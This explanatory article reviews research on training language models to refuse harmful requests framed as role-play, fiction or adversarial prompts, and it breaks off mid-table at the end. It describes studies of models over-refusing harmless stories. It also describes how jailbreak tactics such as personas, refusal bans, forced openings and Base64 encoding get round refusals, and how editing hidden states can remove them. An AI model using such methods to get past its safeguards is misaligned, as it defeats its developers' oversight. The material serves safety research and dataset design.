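# Should preference data deliberately cover role-play, fiction and adversarial framings?

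## How preference data teaches a model when to refuse

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most requests and decline some. They learn which to decline in post-training, the stage after their main training on text. Much of the material for that stage is preference data, which consists of prompts with two candidate replies each and a judgement by a person or another model about which reply is better. The better reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal, but the better reply to a prompt that only resembles one is an answer.

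A user can make the same request of a model in several ways. They may ask outright how to break into a house, ask for a story in which a character explains it, or tell the model to play a burglar who keeps no secrets. A framing is the context around the request, and a plain prompt is a request without a framing. Developers have to decide whether to deliberately include framings in their preference data.

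One view is that preference data must cover these framings, because refusals learned only from plain prompts tend to fail when the same request is framed as fiction or role-play. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports refusal rates of 41.0–99.4% on plain requests and 0–10.4% on the same requests inside role-play. Role-play may not explain the whole drop, since for every model except Gemma the comparison also removed the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, where a model refuses a direct request for help with building a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about it.

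The opposing answer is that such data makes models more likely to refuse fiction and role-play in general. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show how this kind of mistake can arise. They trained a model to refuse harmful queries, then used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from those queries and keep everything else. For example, a query about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. Before training, the model refused 3.63% of these rewritten queries. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, with a weight of 0.8 in the objective, it still refused 71.37%. Xue and colleagues call the harmless wording that remains "refusal triggers". Their experiment was not about fiction, but "write a scene in which" could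 become a trigger if it mostly appears in requests the model is trained to refuse.

Both effects can occur in one model. How much of each a developer gets depends on the prompts, the labels and the training method.

### From a preference pair to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two replies, one marked as better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer samples two replies from a model that has already had some post-training and asks annotators to choose between them. If a user asks how to enter a neighbour's house unnoticed, and one reply declines while the other gives instructions, the annotator marks the refusal as better. If the user asks how to make their own back door harder to force, the annotator should mark a refusal as worse.

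Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that the label decides whether training reinforces refusing or answering. A label based on a misread request can therefore push the model toward refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones. Their labelling system ranks replies by five verdicts, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The same refusal can rank second or second to last, depending on the prompt. After they trained a model on 465 pairs labelled this way, its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones fell from 45.19% to 40.82%, and its refusal rate on toxic prompts also fell, from 86.11% to 84.98%.

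Many developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer. The link between rewards and human choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(reply 1 is better) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

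Here r1 and r2 are the rewards of the two replies. If the refusal has a reward of 3 and the burglary instructions a reward of 1, the gap is 2 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that an annotator prefers the refusal. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices probable by minimising −log P for each pair, where P is the probability of the choice the annotator made. This loss is about 0.13 if the preferred reply's reward is higher by 2, but about 2.13 if it is lower by 2, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly affect training most. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to write replies with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

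Predicted preferences depend only on the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the rewards of all replies to a prompt changes none of these predictions. A comparison made on a plain prompt therefore puts no direct constraint on how the same refusal should score inside a story. It can affect the story only if the network generalises from one prompt to the other, and the network may generalise too little or too much.

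Some reward models favor answering too often, and others favor refusing too often. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested them on prompts that each had one verified better reply and one worse reply, so guessing would score 50%. UltraRM-13b picked the better reply for 94.8% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, but for only 18.0% of dangerous prompts, where the better reply was a refusal. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model tested as a reward model, scored 41.6% and 93.0% on the same two sets. A chat model trained against either one's rewards would pick up its bias.

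### Training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the chat model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. For a prompt x with better reply y⁺ and worse reply y⁻, the loss is:

loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method holds the model near that copy. Each term acts as a reward: a reply scores well if it has become more likely than it used to be. At the start both ratios are 1 and the gap is 0. Say that training has made the refusal four times as likely and the instructions a quarter as likely, with β at 0.1. The gap is then 0.1 × (1.39 + 1.39), or about 0.28, and the sigmoid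 of that is 0.57.

Each training step pushes the log probability of the better reply up and that of the worse one down. The push is strongest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log probabilities, which can widen while both replies become less likely. In a toy example, a refusal could drop from 60% to 30% and the harmful reply from 20% to 1%. This would lower the loss but leave 69% of the probability on replies that no annotator saw.

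Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training models solely to refuse more unsafe prompts can make them refuse fewer. They used DPO to train two models that already refused most such prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one, and probability shifted to compliant replies. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect. The drop disappeared when the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose replies differed most by a measure of the model's internal activity.

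Adding a framed prompt to preference data helps little unless its two replies differ in the behaviour being taught. Irpan and colleagues built such pairs from a model's own replies. They kept harmful requests that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were framed, attached both replies to the framed prompt, and marked the refusal as better.

### Imitation instead of comparison

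Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a prompt and one example reply. It raises the probability of that reply, token by token, but has no worse reply to make less likely. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) classes it as pure imitation learning, in contrast to methods that use preferences. Irpan and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning as a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a framed prompt as it would answer the plain request inside it. They trained the model to respond to the framed prompt with the refusal it gave to the plain one.

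The distinction matters because much of the evidence on framings comes from supervised fine-tuning, including the filing-cabinet figures and the experiments in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper behind the WildJailbreak dataset of plain and framed safety prompts. In that paper, a model fine-tuned on a mix of older public safety data, including "preferred" replies from preference datasets, answered 66.0% of plain harmful test prompts harmfully, compared with 59.1% for a model whose training data contained no refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests a likely reason, which is that a preferred reply only has to be better than the other reply in its pair, so it may not be good enough to imitate.

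Side effects differ as well. In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, DPO often reduced successful attacks at least as much as training the model to imitate its own refusals did, but it made the model less willing to answer harmless requests. Results from supervised fine-tuning are probably a fair guide to which prompts a dataset needs, but they don't reliably predict the size of the effect under DPO.

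### Four types of prompt

Prompts fall into four types, depending on whether they have a framing and whether they ask for something harmful. Research papers often call plain prompts "vanilla", framed prompts "adversarial" and harmless prompts "benign".

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | A user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house while the family is away. | A user asks which doors and windows burglars try first, in order to secure a home. |
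| **Framed** | A user asks for a heist story whose instructions for opening a particular lock would work in real life. | A user asks for a heist story in which a burglar fumbles with a lock in the dark and loses his nerve. |

The two heist stories share a genre, a character and most of their vocabulary, but a reader could use only one of them to open a real door. If a dataset contains harmful prompts framed as stories but no harmless ones, the word "story" predicts refusal perfectly, and a model can lower its loss by refusing stories. If it contains only the harmless stories, the word predicts an answer just as well. When the dataset includes both, genre alone no longer predicts the right response, so the model has to use the content of the request.

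"Framed" also covers contexts that work in different ways. With a persona, the model speaks as someone else, often over many turns, so a refusal breaks character. In fiction and hypotheticals, the model remains the author and writes about imagined events. Other text serves only to prevent a refusal, for example by forbidding common refusal phrases, dictating the reply's opening sentence, or appending a string of gibberish that an optimisation program has found to work.

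Attackers freely combine role-play, fiction and adversarial instructions. Irpan and colleagues give an example that combines a boastful persona with a ban on the usual opening phrases of a refusal, and each WildJailbreak prompt uses two to seven tactics. Novelists, teachers and players of text games have ordinary reasons to ask for characters and invented situations, but hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to forbid the model to decline. A model can therefore treat such a ban as a warning sign with little harm to its users, while treating stories that way would harm them a lot.

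Datasets do not always separate role-play, fiction and adversarial framings. Lyu and Rahmani record a single attribute, "fictional framing", for stories, screenplays, games and characters, and have no attribute for text meant to get around refusals. WildJailbreak creates its framed harmless prompts by applying attack tactics to innocent questions. One prompt puts a question about prejudice against left-handed people in coded language and includes an instruction to ignore earlier rules. A model could learn to answer prompts like this and still refuse to help a crime writer.

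### Two ways to be wrong

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully. The over-refusal rate, also called the false refusal rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 200 harmful prompts and refuses 10 of 50 harmless ones, its attack success rate is 15% and its over-refusal rate is 20%. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate is much use alone.

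Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, estimate both rates, and it helps to measure them separately for plain and framed prompts. One model in *WildTeaming at Scale*, fine-tuned on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but not its harmless ones, refused 10.0% of plain harmless test prompts and 54.4% of framed harmless ones. Testing only plain prompts would have missed most of this over-refusal.

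Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Xue and colleagues searched replies to harmful prompts for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained none. This test is easy to run, but it misjudges role-play. Irpan and colleagues observed that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes stayed in character and avoided the harmful question, which a phrase search would record as a success for the attacker. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, calls refusal "a false binary" because a reply can avoid refusing without supplying the harmful content. A heist scene that is vague about how the lock works is one example.

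## Why refusals learned from plain requests can fail inside a role-play or story

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a plain request may answer it in another form: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They tested 30 kinds of prompt on three leading models of the time, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main test set had 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming.

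### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives compete when a prompt makes refusing go against the other two. For example, a prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic sentence. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the text the model learned from, so it goes on to answer. Wei and colleagues tested this prompt on GPT-4 with 32 requests. The model answered 22% of them harmfully, but only 6% when the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!". It answered 25% harmfully when rules banned the usual wording of a refusal, and 0% when reversed rules encouraged apologies and disclaimers. The two differences amount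 to five and eight replies.

Mismatched generalization means that refusal training covers fewer kinds of text than the model understands. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read it, but had probably seen few or no refusals of encoded requests. When both request and reply were encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, did so for only 3%, mainly because it could not make sense of the encoding.

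If refusal training covers too few kinds of text, adding role-play and fiction to the preference data should help. If the objectives conflict, more examples may shift the balance without removing the conflict. Wei and colleagues thought the conflict probably came from the training objective, not the dataset or the size of the model. Role-play could involve both causes. A refusal would break the instruction to stay in character, and although models have been trained on a great deal of fiction, it may have contained few refusals.

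Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they could only confirm their account indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as a prominent hypothesis about poorly understood failures. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the second cause with attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

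*Jailbroken* also offers an early hint that training a model to refuse harmful role-play can help. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 this way. They tried four popular role-play prompts from a website for sharing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals. Three never worked on Claude, and the fourth drew harmful answers to 9% of the requests. On GPT-4, three of the four worked on at least half of the requests.

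But under two of the four prompts, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature, which GPT-4 answered under all four. An attack that combined several techniques without role-play still drew harmful answers from Claude to 84% of the requests, and every request got a harmful answer under at least one attack. One harmless question cannot establish an over-refusal rate, but the results are what one would expect if Claude had learned to refuse a certain style of prompt.

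### Which parts of a role-play prompt matter

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, by Chowdhury, Chang and Li, goes further because it uses open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and change. The main experiments test Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 920 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. A request for a plan to break into a house might be paired with a request for a plan to secure one. If a model processes the two differently, the cause is then more likely to be the harm than the subject. However, nobody independently checked the counterparts, and the researchers know of one that was still harmful and another that was malformed.

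They then placed both versions in four framings, in which the model had to play an academic threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a security tester simulating an attacker, or an analyst of historical security breaches. None of these professional roles involves writing a story, so the results are stronger evidence about role-play than about fiction.

Each framing has three parts. The persona gives the model a role and an assignment, the scenario presents the request as part of a situation, and the closing instructions set the task, the rules and the format of the answer. Including or omitting each part gives eight combinations. The researchers used the same system message for all eight, which removes the complication in their headline refusal rates. The table shows averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 across both benchmarks and all four framings. The remaining replies were neither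 refusals nor harmful answers.

| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (plain prompt) | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

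Each part of the framing has a modest effect alone. If these effects added up, the full framing would produce harmful answers about 36% of the time, but it produces them 80.2% of the time. A developer who collected prompts with only a persona would therefore get mostly prompts that these models already refuse.

Language models did most of the labelling, with no representative human check, and marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that the increase would still be 9.9 points if every uncertain or in-between label were wrong in the least favourable way. The claim that the parts strengthen each other is less secure, because the same assumption could reverse it.

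### What changes inside the model

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged these states separately for the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference indicates how the model separates the two groups.

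They measured it in two places. One was the request itself. The other was the short run of tokens that marks the start of the model's reply, which the model reads just before it writes its first word. At each place, they compared the difference under the framing with the difference for plain prompts:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

r is the difference for plain prompts, d is the difference for framed prompts, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A score of 1 means the framed difference is as strong as the plain one in the same direction, and 0 means nothing remains in that direction. For example, suppose each state has only two numbers and r is (2, 0). If d is (1.6, 0.5), the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8, and if d is (0.2, 0.5), it is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

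When Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused a plain AdvBench request but did not refuse the framed version, the scores in the later layers were 0.75–0.80 at the request and 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused under the framing, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26–0.30. HarmBench showed the same pattern. Qwen3 did too, but it refused nothing under the four framings, so there were no refusals to compare. Chowdhury and colleagues use "safety relay" for the proposed link between this internal distinction and the decision to refuse. Role-play seems to weaken the link while leaving much of the distinction at the request intact.

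Part of this result follows from the models processing text from left to right. Closing instructions that come after the request cannot alter the request's hidden states, so the high score at the request is evidence only about the persona and the part of the scenario that come before it.

Such a measurement also may not capture harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained a similar measure of harmfulness, so the measure may have responded to how instructions ended. Matching the form of each pair and averaging over the whole request should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

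Some attacks also disrupt the distinction. *HARC* (2026) compares three kinds using separate internal measures of harmfulness and refusal. DAN, a persona prompt, lowered the refusal measure but left the harmfulness measure high, in line with the safety relay result. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, lowered the harmfulness measure. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also compares how much different jailbreaks change the harmfulness measure at the end of a request. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the model still recognises the harm under some persona prompts, but not under adversarial prompts in general.

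This evidence does not settle which of the two causes from 2023 applies in role-play. Closing instructions combined with a scenario have a strong effect, which fits competing objectives. But a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and still does not refuse could have learned a refusal habit that generalises less widely than its ability to recognise harm.

### Restoring refusals by changing internal states

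Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the states at the start of the reply affect refusal or only change along with it. For framed harmful prompts that the model had answered, they added back the part of the harmful-harmless difference that the framing had removed. At the best settings, Llama then refused 100% of these prompts under all four framings. Results varied elsewhere; for Qwen3 on AdvBench, the change restored nearly every refusal under two framings but only 0.2% under the military one. In the opposite test, removing the difference from plain harmful prompts made models stop refusing up to 96.8% of them. The researchers built and tested these changes on the same requests, so the highest figures are probably optimistic.

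In a later experiment on Llama, researchers fixed the settings before the final test and targeted three attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens. For each framed request with a scenario and closing instructions, they replaced the heads' output with what the same heads had produced for that request without the scenario. Across 258 requests, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points and refusals rose by 62.8. Replacing the output of random groups of other heads did not have this effect. At least 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses, so this was more a repeat with fixed settings than a test on new material.

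The results for harmless requests matter most for training. In one set of experiments, researchers measured how adding the scenario changed the model's internal states for harmful requests, on average. They then subtracted that average change from the states for both harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the effects in percentage points, averaged over two framings and two layers.

| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
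|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 | −13.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Llama | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma | −71.7 | +87.4 |

The models in which this worked best against harmful requests also refused harmless requests most often, but the tradeoff varied. In Llama, reversing the effect of the closing instructions reduced harmful answers by 29.4 points and increased refusals of harmless requests by only 2.7 points.

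Replacing the output of the three attention heads raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. This doesn't show that the method preserves good replies, because the replies to those requests were poor to begin with. Before any change, only 14.3% gave useful help, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The automated judge also found harmful material in 31.4% of them, which could be real or a labelling error.

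### What this means for preference data

If a model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests inside a role-play, training examples with that framing only need to teach it to act on the distinction. A preference pair that ranks a refusal above a harmful answer to the same role-play prompt targets the choice between refusing and complying, since the two replies usually diverge in their first few words.

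The same pair could also turn the framing into a refusal trigger of the kind Xue and colleagues describe. A similar problem arose in the experiment that reversed an average change. The researchers derived that change from harmful requests alone, and reversing it made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Replacing the output of attention heads was more selective, perhaps because it used what the model had computed for each request. Consistency training also works request by request. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to several parts of a model.

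These remain analogies, because Chowdhury and colleagues trained no model on new preference data. Changing hidden states while a model runs shows that those states influence refusal, but not whether preference pairs would produce the same change, how many pairs it would take, or whether the effect would carry over to a new persona. The numbers may also differ for larger models. In a further test on Llama-3.1-70B, the security-tester framing raised harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, but the model still refused 64.8% of the requests.

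Other research gives developers a reason not to let models treat role-play itself as a warning sign. *RoleCDE* (2026) tested role-playing models on dilemmas in which a character's values conflicted with the model's trained ones, and the models usually kept to their training. Roles can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles such as mother or judge and had role-based critics revise their answers. With DeepSeek-V3, this cut unsafe replies on WildJailbreak from 81.4% to 3.6% without any training. The critics may account for much of the improvement, but the method would not work on a model that had learned to refuse whenever it received a role.

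## Where role-play and adversarial prompts come from

The role-play prompts a developer collects partly determine whether a model learns to treat role-play as a warning sign. Developers extract these prompts from real chats, generate them with other models, or pay people to write them. They use all three methods to look for prompts that make a model misbehave, so they find very little harmless role-play or fiction.

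### Paying people to attack a model

Anthropic released one of the early large collections of adversarial prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers saw a few example topics but chose their own, and kept each conversation to one topic. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so the method produced preference pairs as well as prompts. Anthropic trained a reward model on the pairs from 17,739 of these attempts.

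Workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful, and the dataset includes the failures. When an attack fails, both replies may be refusals. Razin and colleagues found that such pairs do little to teach a model when to refuse.

The way Anthropic paid people also affected the data. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, changing only the target and the first letter. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

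The released dataset also has a known gap in role-play. When Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic attacked the models informally, they found that one would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character. They called such prompts "roleplay attacks" and gave them as an example of what the dataset lacked. They had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and later suggested combining that freedom with a list of attack types.

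For Llama 2, a family of models released in 2023, Meta gave its annotators a list of risk categories (the harmful subject) and a list of attack styles (the way of asking), and each prompt they wrote combined the two. The risk categories covered crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice such as medical advice. The attack styles included false premises, misspellings, metaphors and role-playing. Crossing the two lists makes gaps easy to spot, such as a lack of role-play about medical advice. After writing a prompt, annotators compared several replies to it and chose the safest.

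Meta also had more than 350 people, including experts in creative writing, attack the models, and used the results in training. One participant reported that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got early versions to produce content they otherwise would not. This gave Meta harmful prompts with creative framings from people who know how fiction works. But because their task was to find failures, they had no reason to submit ordinary fiction, such as a harmless chapter of a novel.

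In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a small model in three rounds. They took most prompts for the first round from public safety datasets, including Anthropic's. The model soon handled most of these safely, so before the second and third rounds researchers attacked the current version and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original set had missed.

Dai and colleagues sorted the successful attacks into four types. In one, "scenario assumptions", the attacker has the model play a role or places it in an imagined situation. In their example, an attacker asked the model to argue as someone prejudiced against a religious group would, and it did. In two other types, the attacker asked for the positive side of something harmful, or hid a harmful instruction among several commands. They attributed these three types to the model's tendency to follow instructions, which matches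 the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. In the fourth type, the model refused or criticised a request but gave harmful information anyway.

Repeated rounds of attacks can add framings that the first prompts lacked. However, these rounds target one model's weaknesses, and attackers have little reason to record a role-play that the model handles well.

### Mining real chats

*WildTeaming at Scale* looked for tactics that chatbot users had invented without any instruction to attack a model. The researchers used two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and worked in five steps:

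1. They selected conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the message or the reply.
2. They sent each message to a model with light safety training and kept those that it answered harmfully, about 16,850 in all.
3. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand.
4. GPT-4 separated the plain request in each message from the tactics around it, and described any tactics that were not on the list.
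5. A program grouped tactics whose definitions had similar meanings.

This produced 105,438 tactics in 5,688 clusters. The tactics include writing in a particular genre, opening with a content warning, presenting harm as humour, and blaming the model in advance for not complying.

To compose new attacks, the researchers drew several tactics at random and had a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One classifier rejected rewrites that had drifted off topic, and another rejected those that were no longer risky enough. If either rejected a rewrite, the model tried again. In a test on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the two classifiers cut the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46.

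The real-world prompts contained an average of 6.26 tactics each, compared with 1.77 to 2.07 in three older public safety datasets, including Anthropic's. This suggests that training data was much simpler than the attacks models face. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers kept only real-world prompts that got past a safety-trained model, which probably favoured elaborate ones. The cluster counts are even harder to compare, because the 5,688 clusters came from 16,854 prompts, while each older dataset's 66 to 84 clusters came from a sample of 500.

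Mining finds tactics that a developer might never think of, but the first two steps discard a lot. Restricting the search to single messages excludes role-play that becomes harmful gradually over a long conversation. If a user asked for a crime story and the moderation tool flagged nothing in the exchange, the prompt never entered the pool. If the tool flagged a violent but acceptable story, the second step still removed it unless the model's reply counted as harmful.

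WildJailbreak contains 82,728 framed harmful prompts and 78,706 framed harmless ones, so about 51% of its framed prompts are harmful. The researchers had to make the harmless ones separately, so they are not stories that real users requested.

### Generating prompts over a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, automated the crossing of risks and styles. Their grid has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, one of which is role play, and each of its 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

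1. A program picks an existing prompt and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, changing first the risk and then the style. A role-play about planning a crime might become a misspelled request about fraud.
3. The program discards the rewrite if it is too similar to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt, and another model judges whether this reply is more unsafe than the reply to the cell's current prompt. If it is, the new prompt takes the cell.

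After 2,000 repetitions, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B. Without the similarity check, 99% did, but the prompts were much more alike because the search reused the same effective wording in many cells. Selecting prompts only by success rate would have given a developer a less varied training set.

Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 1,200 of the generated prompts, each paired with a refusal. The attack success rate on 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but it reached 39% when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model. The first test probably overstated the improvement, because its prompts came from the same kind of search as the training data.

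The model's helpfulness score fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed this to training only on attacks and expected mixing in helpful data to prevent it. The score was based on general requests for help, so a new tendency to refuse harmless role-play might not have lowered it.

A grid covers only the risks and styles its designers list. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) increased the variety within cells by keeping every prompt that scored above a threshold. Against one model, this produced 10,418 prompts instead of 100. The score is the probability that a judge model considers the reply unsafe, and the threshold was 0.6, so an innocent story would normally score too low to be kept.

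In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) divided risks more finely. They combined 2,255 specific terms with six styles of question to generate about 128,000 prompts, spread evenly over the terms. One style was role play, which they defined as giving the model a role "as a means to circumvent its safety restrictions", a definition that excludes harmless role-play.

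Zhang and colleagues' method also shows how new datasets can inherit the gaps of old ones. They based their styles on Meta's work for Llama 2 and took example questions from Anthropic's red-team data. They then trained an automated attacker to imitate the human side of Anthropic's 38,961 conversations. If those conversations contained little role-play, the attacker had few examples of it to learn from.

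### How a framing becomes a sign of harm

To see what this kind of selection does, suppose users send a chatbot 10,000 requests for stories, of which 200 are harmful. A developer selects training prompts from these requests with a filter that picks out nearly all the harmful ones and very few harmless ones, then adds 5,000 plain prompts from other sources.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
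|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories that users request | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Stories in the training data | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Plain prompts in the training data | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

The probability that a training prompt is harmful, given that it asks for a story, is:

P(harmful | story) = 190 / (190 + 10) = 0.95

A model that refused every story would be right about 190 of the 200 stories in its training data (95%), but wrong about 9,800 of the 10,000 that users request. Adding 180 harmless stories to the training data would reduce the 95% to 50%. Adding harmless prompts that aren't stories would not change it, because the percentage counts only stories.

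Models do pick up shortcuts of this kind, although a model might still learn to judge each story by its content, which also predicts the right response. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were always positive and the rest always negative. A model trained on them learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which training on filtered reviews made a model less accurate on reviews with the opposite pattern. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately created stronger correlations than a developer would usually get by accident.

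*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that attackers can exploit this to get around refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on attacks alone refused 74–84% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. That fell to 30–51% when the training data included an equal number of similarly framed harmless prompts.

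### What developers have disclosed

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tried to balance its data by collecting "borderline prompts" that resembled its adversarial ones. It included both kinds in the preference data for DPO.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes its training data, but framings are still not easy to count. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes that the preference data for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B model contains 378,301 pairs. None of the sources has a safety label, although some pairs reuse safety prompts from supervised fine-tuning. Anyone who wanted to count the role-play pairs would have to search the prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 tested its next generation of models during training runs on both harmful and harmless framed prompts from WildJailbreak. Testing on both kinds can alert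 a developer to a one-sided dataset before training is finished.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a way to make the same framing appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. A language model replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled blanks, translates the rest, and fills the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. For example, a request for a scene in which a character explains how to make an illegal drug could become a request for the same scene about bread. The researchers started with 2,500 harmful prompts and produced about 207,000 harmless ones in 44 languages, along with a larger number of harmful ones.

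However, harmless versions are difficult to produce automatically. In a small study, safety experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. If preference data includes such prompts and marks an answer as better than a refusal, it could teach the model to comply with harmful requests. The method also starts from harmful prompts, so it does not produce the kinds of stories people write when they are not trying to get around a refusal.

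Neuwinger and colleagues also tested existing models by placing prompts inside ten known jailbreak framings. The table compares the results with those for prompts without these framings. The comparison is approximate because the framed tests used a smaller set of prompts.

| Model | Refusals of harmless prompts, without → with jailbreak framing | Harmful answers to harmful prompts, without → with jailbreak framing |
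|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.8% → 56.0% | 0.3% → 0.2% |
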